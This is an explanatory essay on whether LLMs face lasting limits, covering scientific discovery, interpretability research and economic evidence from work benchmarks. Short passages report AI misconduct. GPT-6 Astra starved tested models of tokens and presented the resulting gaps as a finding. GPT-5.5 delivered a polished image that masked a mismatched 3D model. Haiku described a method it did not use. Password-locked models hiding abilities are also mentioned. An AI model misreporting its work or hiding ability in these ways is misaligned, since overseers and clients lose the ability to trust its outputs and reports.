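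Predictions that AI will succeed by a certain date have the opposite problem. The date can pass without success, and when the predictions come true, people soon take the achievement for granted. A list of famous AI predictions from the 1960s therefore makes optimists look foolish. In both cases, people remember the most confident statements by the most famous people, who may not have been typical.

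A fairer record would follow every claim made in a given year, including the vague and forgotten ones. Benchmarks come closer to this because their launch dates and scores are public. But their designers usually choose questions whose answers a program can check, and these questions also suit reinforcement learning best. Models' rapid progress on FrontierMath is therefore a good reason to doubt claimed limits in mathematics, but a weaker one for tasks where success is slow or hard to judge.

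### Current claims of lasting limits

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes science in a closed domain, where researchers agree on what exists and what counts as data, from science in which they are still deciding this. He holds that scientists settle such questions by developing new language together, and that a machine outside their community can't take part. Mathematics and protein folding are closed domains, so success in them cannot refute his argument. In the 1980s, a program called BACON rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but people had given it clean data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out what to look for.

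The article's introduction, which is not in Collins's own voice, concludes that without such involvement AI can "never" make a genuine scientific discovery. Collins himself answers "Not yet" to the question of whether machines can reproduce human intelligence. His argument would be refuted if a model, without a human researcher supplying the idea, proposed a new concept in an unsettled field and the specialists adopted it because it helped them decide what counted as evidence. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, but Collins could reply that the problems were already well defined. If models become regular participants in scientific discussions, their success might also confirm his view that membership is what matters, so this ambiguity would need to be settled beforehand.

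Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a related argument in *LLMs can't jump*, which 冷眸 (2026) translates and explains in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*. Zahavy accepts that LLMs are good at finding patterns and drawing conclusions from axioms, but argues that they lack abduction, the leap to a new hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. Einstein developed general relativity when Newton's theory had only tiny errors, so a learning algorithm would have had little error to reduce. He was guided by imagining what a person in a falling lift would feel, and Zahavy thinks a machine would need something like a simulated physical world to do the same.

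Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that could refute this. A developer would train a model only on what people knew in 1901 and see whether it could arrive at special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. Huxiu's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), which describes the test, predicts the model would fail because it would keep looking for answers within the old framework. Success would be strong evidence if no later physics had leaked into the training data, but failure would be much harder to interpret, since there may be too little text from before 1901 to train a capable model.

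The strongest language comes from Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They say a task lies beyond a model's novelty horizon if it requires going outside the "convex hull" of the training data, needs causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't contain, or depends on information from after the training period. They asked an LLM to write scripts to generate data for a short circuit protected by diodes, once from basic details and once from the full experimental procedure, and compared the output with real measurements.

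The invented data were clearly wrong. Separate measurements of voltage, current and resistance never agree perfectly in a real experiment, and in the real data they differed by about 0.006 ohms. In the generated data the difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, no more than rounding error, presumably because the scripts had calculated one quantity from the others. With the full procedure, all the generated voltages also fell below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect. This is good evidence against using such scripts in place of measurements, but it doesn't show that a model could not discover anything new. A physicist who had to invent the readings might also get the noise wrong.

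A bigger problem with the definition is that networks routinely handle inputs outside the convex hull correctly. The convex hull of a set of examples contains every weighted average of them. With the thousands of dimensions that describe text or images, almost any new input lies outside the hull, as Randall Balestriero and colleagues showed for standard image collections in 2021. A user can also easily get around the condition about recent information by putting the information in the prompt. A fair test of what remains of the claim would be to have a model predict the behaviour of an unfamiliar circuit before anyone measured it, and compare its errors with those of physicists given the same description. If the model did as well as the physicists on a range of circuits, the claim would fail.

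*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) makes a more modest claim, with much more data behind it. In it, 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models without reasoning produced narrow sets of similar ideas, while reasoning models ranged more widely. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an expected effect does not exist, whereas people did so more freely. The limit would end if a single model proposed null hypotheses unprompted as often as scientists do. That would not make the study wrong, because its claim is explicitly about contemporary systems.

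Arguments about continual learning concern what happens after training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that LLMs "don't get better over time the way a human would". A new employee makes mistakes, gets feedback and is much more useful after six months. A deployed model usually keeps the same parameters, so it can use what it learns from a conversation only while the text is in its context window. A scaffold can save notes for later, but notes may be a poor way to pass on a skill. Patel's example is trying to teach someone the saxophone through a written description. The model could also be trained further on each day's work, but networks that learn new material tend to lose some of what they learned before.

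Time horizons don't measure this difference, because METR compares models with people who are new to a project. METR warns that someone familiar with the work would be faster. To test the claim, an employer could give a model and several new employees the same job for six months, with the same feedback, and measure how much each improved on tasks they had not seen. Comparing the model with a fresh copy given the same documents would show how much of its gain came from experience. If the experienced model improved as much as the employees and kept its old skills, the claim would be refuted for that job. The transformer design allows developers to update a model's parameters after release, so the present evidence supports a limit on how companies train and deploy models, not on what a language model could ever learn.

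Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on its own index, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. The tasks did not isolate the ability to learn on the job, so poor judgment or missing context could also explain the result. Repeating the test after each model had spent several months on the same work, with these results as a baseline, would help tell these explanations apart.

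## What the internals of a model can tell us about its limits

Developers can read every parameter of an LLM and record every number it computes while answering, yet they cannot explain most of what it does. Anthropic admits this about its own models in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. An LLM's methods come from training rather than direct programming, and they take the form of billions of numbers. These numbers describe the network completely, but a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. LLMs are opaque because we lack a shorter description that people can reason with, such as "this part works out which state the city is in, and that part looks up the state's capital".

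After a failed test, such a description would help to tell a missing ability from a badly put question.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

In research on models' internals, a circuit is a group of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. (These circuits are different from the logical circuits of complexity theory.) Single neurons make poor components because most respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a replacement network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The replacement has 30 million units called features, few of which are active at any moment. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.

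For a given prompt, software estimates how much each active feature contributes to each later one. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes this contribution as the feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later feature. Researchers then discard the weak links and group similar features by hand. The resulting diagram is only a hypothesis, because the replacement network imitates the original imperfectly. In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best replacement network had a token accuracy of 59%.

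Such a diagram can be tested by intervening in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". The diagram showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which helped to produce "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals. So Haiku worked out the state on the way to the answer, in a single forward pass, and did not rely only on a memorised sentence. The diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

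Researchers can easily pick the wrong feature to explain a model's answer if they don't test it with an intervention. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both seemed to represent green and were both active when a model had to name the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. When the question was about the code for green on a web page, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

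Researchers can also test a whole circuit by interfering with everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a benchmark that runs this test on 12 combinations of task and model.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Haiku added two-digit numbers along two paths at once. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

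The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in astronomical tables and academic references. In one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to supply the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku had learned a piece of arithmetic it could reuse, since a memorised reference would not have changed in this way.

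Tracing can also help explain hallucination. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Researchers could make the model behave as if it knew something it did not by intervening on these features. In one case without intervention, Haiku invented a paper by a real researcher, apparently because the name was familiar enough to suppress the default. This looks like a badly set threshold, which further training could adjust.

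### How far tracing reaches

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even their diagrams capture only a small part of what the model does. These cases show that a mechanism exists in some contexts, but not how common it is.

Other groups have since reproduced many of the findings on small open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The joint account introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describes the diagrams as "execution traces". A trace can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other research suggests that LLMs arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. This structure doesn't appear in the traces, which break it up into separate memorised facts.

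The original method also did not explain why the model attends to particular tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended it to do so in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the slow work of describing features. They also found groups of features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that were responsible for harmful advice after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals).

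The descriptions may not be very stable. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested five families of small open models on reworded sentences. Replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 most active features in place, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. A complete rewording left roughly 5 to 14. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since 21% of the one-word replacements in one experiment changed the next-token prediction. Even so, it would be unwise to conclude that a model lacks a concept because a feature is inactive on one wording.

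### A limit on memory

Some limits can be calculated from a model's size, without knowing what any of its parameters do. If the parameters take up *B* bits, the model can be in at most 2ᴮ different states, so it cannot store more than *B* bits about its training data. As *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) notes, *B* is at most the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. A model with one billion parameters in the common 16-bit format can therefore store at most 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes.

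In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the space in a model's parameters training fills. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so the sequences contained no pattern to learn. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence carries 704. If a trained model gives a sequence a probability *p*, someone with access to the model needs only −log₂ *p* bits to write the sequence down, and the model has stored the rest. For example, if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, that person needs one bit per token, or 64 bits, and the model has stored the other 640. As the researchers added sequences, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter.

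At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. That is enough for about 5 million of the random sequences. A birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so the same space would hold about 420 million birthdays if the model stored nothing else, not even English grammar.

| Bits per parameter | Source of the figure | Space in a one-billion-parameter model | Birthdays |
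|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Size of the number format | 2 GB | 1.9 billion |
| 3.6 | Morris and colleagues | 450 MB | 420 million |
| 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li, with invented facts | 250 MB | 235 million |
| 0.78 | A later experiment with random labels | 98 MB | 92 million |

Only the first row is a strict upper bound. Morris and colleagues point out that training may not find the best parameters, so their figure is a lower bound on what the network could hold. They measured it on models with at most about 20 million parameters, so applying it to a billion is an extrapolation. Using 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 added little storage, raising the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The 2-bit figure comes from earlier work that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews. The 0.78 comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which followed Morris and colleagues' approach with another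 family of transformers. The number of bits stored per parameter evidently depends on the network, the data and the training.

Even so, the estimate is useful for comparing a model's capacity with the size of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that. The model therefore cannot be a copy of its training text and has to rely mostly on patterns that apply to many texts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses the relation between size and capacity in reverse, estimating the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they can recall.

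The ceiling limits how many unrelated facts a model can recall without a database, but we can infer very little from it about the model's skills, because a short rule can cover any number of cases. A table of all 81 million products of two four-digit numbers would take about 2.2 billion bits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network that does long multiplication with 321 parameters.

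### Diagnosing and repairing multiplication

Transformers can still fail to learn that short rule. Bai and colleagues trained a small network in the standard way, and it got about 81% of the individual digits right but almost never a whole product. To find out what it lacked, they compared its internals with those of the network that had succeeded through implicit chain of thought.

They first changed one digit of a factor at a time and recorded how the scores for each digit of the product changed, using 1,000 problems for each combination. In the successful network, the scores for the middle digits of the product changed with every factor digit that should affect them. In the failed network, they did not change with some of those digits.

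They then looked for the running sum, which for each column is the sum of its digit products plus the carry from the column to its right. In 12 × 34, the running sums from the right are 2 × 4 = 8, then 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, then 1 × 3 + the carried 1 = 4. The last digits of these sums, written from right to left, give 408. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's internal values, recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one.

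This suggested a repair. Bai and colleagues added a small output that had to predict the running sum at each digit, and trained the network to minimise

total loss = next-token loss + *λ* × average squared error of the running sum,

where *λ* sets the weight of the second part. With no written steps in the training data, the two-layer network now got 99% of the problems right.

The repair confirms that the training method caused the failure. It is weaker evidence for the explanation that standard training fails to connect distant digits, because supplying a key intermediate result would probably help even if that explanation were partly wrong. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* argues that the distance comes from writing the problem on one line, since each step on a two-dimensional grid involves only neighbouring cells. Both accounts could be right, because LLMs receive their problems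 on one line.

Bai and colleagues describe their repair as specific to this task. It requires knowing which intermediate result the network needs, and nobody could write down that result for a task such as judging a legal argument. The reply from March 2026 changes the layout and the network but does not extend the repair to large language models.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

A proof could cover every input, whereas a circuit diagram explains one prompt and a probe finds one quantity. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then proved a minimum accuracy for each one.

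The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (almost 17 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation, and would be infeasible for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs by working out how the networks operate. The attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in size, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the network then copies whatever it attends to.

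Because attention takes a weighted average, many inputs do not need separate checks. If the network is right on inputs such as 12, 12, 63, 5 and 40, 40, 63, 5, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on 12, 40, 63, 5. Even shorter proofs group more cases together and assume the worst case for each group.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
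| Try every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group cases, with careful handling of errors | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one of the error-handling methods | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Still shorter proofs lose much more, because wherever the researchers did not understand how small errors combine, they had to assume the worst possible combination. In a deep network, that assumption makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. If each layer could double an error, an error of one millionth would grow to 268 after 28 layers. Real errors mostly don't grow this way, but a proof can rely on that only if it shows why.

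Others have applied the method to modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and to related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how software could in principle build such a proof from a network's features, and tests this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds are meaningful for single layers but not for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff, who used formal verification to check how closely replacement networks match the original, also had to work layer by layer.

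Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies, which are lower bounds on ability. Their template allows any score, so a proof could also establish a minimum error rate. That would put an upper bound on the network's accuracy on those inputs, which no number of failed tests can do. But this kind of bound is meaningless for a model of children's stories, so we are a long way from using it to learn anything about GPT-6 Astra.

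### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that LLMs cannot be fully explained. If they could, there would be a set of readable rules that describes an LLM's behaviour on every input. These rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules collected from human experts. But expert systems are much weaker than LLMs, so no such set of rules can exist. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of LLMs are exactly those that readable rules cannot capture.

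The weak point is the comparison with expert systems. The rules people managed to write down in the 1980s were weaker than LLMs, but other sets of readable rules might not be, including any that researchers might one day extract from a trained network.

In one sense, a complete set of rules already exists. An LLM multiplies and adds numbers according to its parameters, and each of these operations is readable, but the full list is far too long to be useful to a reader. Cheng argues that the problem is interdependence rather than length, because separate rules cannot describe variables that continuously depend on one another. He gives the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose best wrist angle depends on the depth of the blade, which depends on the force he has used, and so on. But computers run LLMs in discrete steps, and a 16-bit parameter has at most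 65,536 possible values. Short formulas can also describe continuous dependence. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, describes in one line how all the planets pull on one another at every moment.

Cheng also considers whether LLMs could do the explaining. The paper cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem as an argument against an LLM explaining itself, but that theorem is about what formal systems can prove. It doesn't prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself, and writing a program that prints its own code is a standard exercise. Cheng also objects that if a larger model explained a smaller one, someone would have to explain the larger one. But people can test an explanation without understanding the model that produced it. In *ADAG*, a language model writes the descriptions, and researchers can check them by changing the features and seeing what happens.

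Even if no complete set of rules existed, rules could still fully describe some valuable things. Multiplication is one example, because the method taught in school covers it completely.

Explanations can be useful even without a complete list of rules. Cheng accepts that local and approximate understanding is still valuable for science and safety, and the experiments support this. A partial account of Haiku predicted what would happen when researchers replaced Texas with California, and a partial account of multiplication led to a repair. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations by accuracy and simplicity, so an explanation can be incomplete and still good. Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs, which is compatible with a short proof that guarantees 95.3%.

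A complete account of a frontier model would plausibly be too long for anyone to use. Better concepts could shorten it, though nobody knows by how much.

### Which limits opacity hides

Researchers can study the limits on all computers even though models are opaque, because the proofs of those limits don't depend on a network's parameters. They can also study the limits of an architecture, since the TC⁰ theorem and the memory ceiling hold whatever the network has learned. The main evidence for the limits of a training method comes from training networks in different ways and comparing them. Examining the networks' internals can then help to find the cause, as it did with multiplication.

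When a limit belongs to a model together with its scaffold (the software around it), how much the model's internals matter depends on which part imposes the limit. If the scaffold gives the model no way to send email, the model cannot send email, however little anyone understands its parameters. Cheng recommends such restrictions because they don't depend on that understanding. If the limit is supposed to come from the model itself, the scaffold only adds more conditions to examine.

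The difficulty of interpreting a model's internals most weakens claims about a single trained model. The memory ceiling still applies, but to show that a frontier model cannot do some task under any prompt, researchers would need an account of how it works that covers every input, and they have that only for toy networks. Failing to find a circuit for an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and that tracing would reveal an existing ability a quarter of the time, a figure based loosely on the share of prompts on which tracing succeeds. A failed search then lowers the chance only to 43%. Fine-tuning is usually a better test for now. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability in password-locked models, and researchers didn't need to know where in the network that ability was.

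## Economic forecasts and evidence from work

Economists who forecast the effects of AI have to make assumptions about what LLMs will be able to do, even where no theorem or test has settled it. They usually assume a share of tasks that LLMs can do, and their forecasts are very sensitive to that share.

### From a share of tasks to a growth rate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. As long as the changes are small,

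productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saved on those tasks.

To estimate the share of tasks, Acemoglu started from ratings suggesting that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks in the American economy, weighted by their value. A study of computer vision suggested that automation would be profitable within ten years for only 23% of such tasks, which leaves 4.6%. To estimate the cost saving on those tasks, he averaged two experiments, one in which AI saved 40% of the time on professional writing and one in which it raised productivity in customer support by 14%. This gives a saving of 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total saving is 14.4%. The productivity gain is then 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder to learn than those in the experiments.

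The table shows what happens to the 0.66% under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saved | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Firms use AI for every task it could affect | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| AI affects 30% of tasks | 30% | 14.4% | 4.3% | 0.42% |
| The same, and AI saves all the labour costs | 30% | 53.5% | 16% | 1.5% |

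The last row applies a formula meant for small changes to a larger one, so it is only a rough guide. Moving from the first row to the second requires no improvement in AI, because the 23% is an assumption about profitability. The 14.4% depends on the ability of the systems people used in the experiments, which predate GPT-4.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but includes more occupations and bases its pace of adoption on that of the commercial web and cloud computing. It projects a gain of about 1.5% by 2035. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes the framework itself for omitting the channels that could matter most. For instance, if AI made research more productive, the growth rate could rise year after year, whereas making tasks cheaper raises the level of output only once.

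Forecasts of very fast growth assume that machines will be able to do most or all cognitive work. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found it plausible, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), that such machines would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, though they thought high confidence was unwarranted. A lasting limit on what machines can do would matter much more to these forecasts than to forecasts of slower growth. Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a chain with "weak links", in which slowly improving tasks hold back total output. When they freeze the set of automated tasks in their model, productivity growth falls sharply, even though machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do.

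In the extreme case where every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions and machines do a share *a* of the work for free, people can produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as much as before by concentrating on the rest. That is 1.4 times as much when machines do 30% of the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles output, while in Acemoglu's formula an extra percentage point always adds 0.14%. Forecasters who expect AI to do nearly all tasks therefore most need to know whether it can do the last few.

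### Rating which tasks are exposed

The 19.9% is based on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. People and GPT-4 read descriptions of the tasks in American occupations and judged whether an LLM could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. They rated about 15% of tasks as exposed with a chatbot alone, and 47–56% when they included software that might be built around the model.

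Nobody in the study did any of the tasks, so the ratings are predictions about ability. They cover the whole economy with little effort, which no experiment could do, but the assumption about software alone more than triples the result. "Exposed" also describes both tasks that AI helps people do and tasks that it takes away from them. This distinction seems to matter, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that employment trends across occupations correlate with how much people use AI to automate work, but not with how much they use it as an aid.

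### Testing models on paid work

A second approach is to test models on the work itself. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) contains tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compare a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. According to Towards AI's *TAI #183*, GPT-4o won or tied 12.4% of the comparisons, GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% in December 2025.

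The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. GPT-5.2 met that standard on only 2.5% of the projects. Both tests measure whether the AI matched a professional, so most of the gap between 2.5% and 70.9% must come from the choice of work and how the model was set up.

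The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached a success rate of 15.8% by July 2026. Less than eight months earlier, the best rate had been 2.5%. Some of the increase probably comes from better scaffolds. The new models ran in their makers' own coding tools with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. The success rate did not fall for projects that had taken people longer, so time horizons would poorly describe performance on this kind of work.

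The evaluators' work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and delivered it with a crude 3D model that didn't match. Evaluators could notice the mismatch only by opening the 3D model.

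Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP, because they expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. Their objection is a good reason to use another test for tracking the best models, but not for estimating effects on the whole economy.

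Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, in five areas including graphic design and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

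Hong concluded in November that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short. This result is slightly less damning than it sounds, because models will keep failing a test that drops the tasks they have mastered. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Experiments with people at work

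Most people who use AI at work use it as an aid, so a third approach measures how much faster it makes them. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks they wanted to do in their own projects, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a serious problem for any survey that asks people how much AI helps them.

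In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten from the original study, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that grows as the tools improve. Some declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger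 than its estimates.

Measuring speed can also overstate the value AI adds, because people with AI may choose different work. A researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand, but she would never have bothered to build it without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI.

None of this evidence supports a lasting limit. The 19% slowdown was a fair result for people who knew their projects very well and were using the tools of early 2025. A year later, METR believed the effect had probably reversed.

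### Why ability does not determine employment

Even a model that can do a task may not be worth using if its work needs checking. If a person takes 1 unit of time to do the task and *c* units to check the AI's result, and the AI's success rate is *p*, then checking every result and redoing the failures takes an average of *c* + (1 − *p*). Using AI therefore saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*. At a success rate of 90%, a check that takes 30% as long as the task reduces the work by 60%. If checking takes as long as doing the task, even a perfect model saves no time unless people trust it enough to stop checking. Reliability therefore matters more than average quality, particularly where small errors accumulate over a long task or a single mistake has serious consequences.

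The Remote Labor Index, whose projects cost $600 on average, offers a rough example. A client who tried Fable 5 first, and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, would avoid the fee on 15.8% of projects, saving an average of $95 per project. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, though it often used less, and the client would also have to check the results. Kan and colleagues similarly say that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

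Jobs also consist of many tasks. Mollick (2026) remarks in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one of them in most jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they do. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals kept hiring them. The law may also require a doctor to sign a report, in which case an accurate program can shorten the doctor's work but cannot provide the signature.

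The same AI capability can then raise or lower employment, depending on demand. If AI reduces the labour needed for each customer call by 30%, and the price falls with it, employment stays the same only if the number of calls rises by 43%. Employment falls by 16% if calls rise by 20%, and grows by 19% if they rise by 70%.

### How quickly firms adopt AI

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most influential case that AI will change the economy slowly. They treat invention, product development and adoption as separate stages, and expect adoption to take decades. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to reorganise their buildings and work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, although it accounted for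 only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. On their view, benchmark scores can jump within months without much effect on the economy.

One reply is that AI may remove the obstacles to its own adoption. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker", which a company could put to work much as it would a new employee. Unlike an electric motor, such a worker could help to reorganise the workplace it joins. The results at Epoch suggest that models could not yet fill that role in November 2026.

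*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects that many professionals start using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. It also argues that AI companies could speed up their own research long before the rest of the economy adapts. Some evidence for this comes from programming. Epoch AI examined changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models estimated those times, and one project at an AI company is not typical.

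People from both camps later agreed in a joint article that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that a system this capable would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of the dispute over adoption is therefore about whether current limits will last.

### Call centres, layoffs and output

Call centres are a good place to look for effects on employment, because LLMs can hold a conversation and much of the work follows a script. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The latest eight of the 70 quarterly figures since 2009 are the only ones that were lower than a year earlier.

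*AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reported rapid growth in overseas call centres. These reports can be consistent with a global decline, because Revelio Labs found that the losses began in rich countries, and the Philippine figure includes other office services as well as call centres. Companies may have moved some jobs abroad while automating others.

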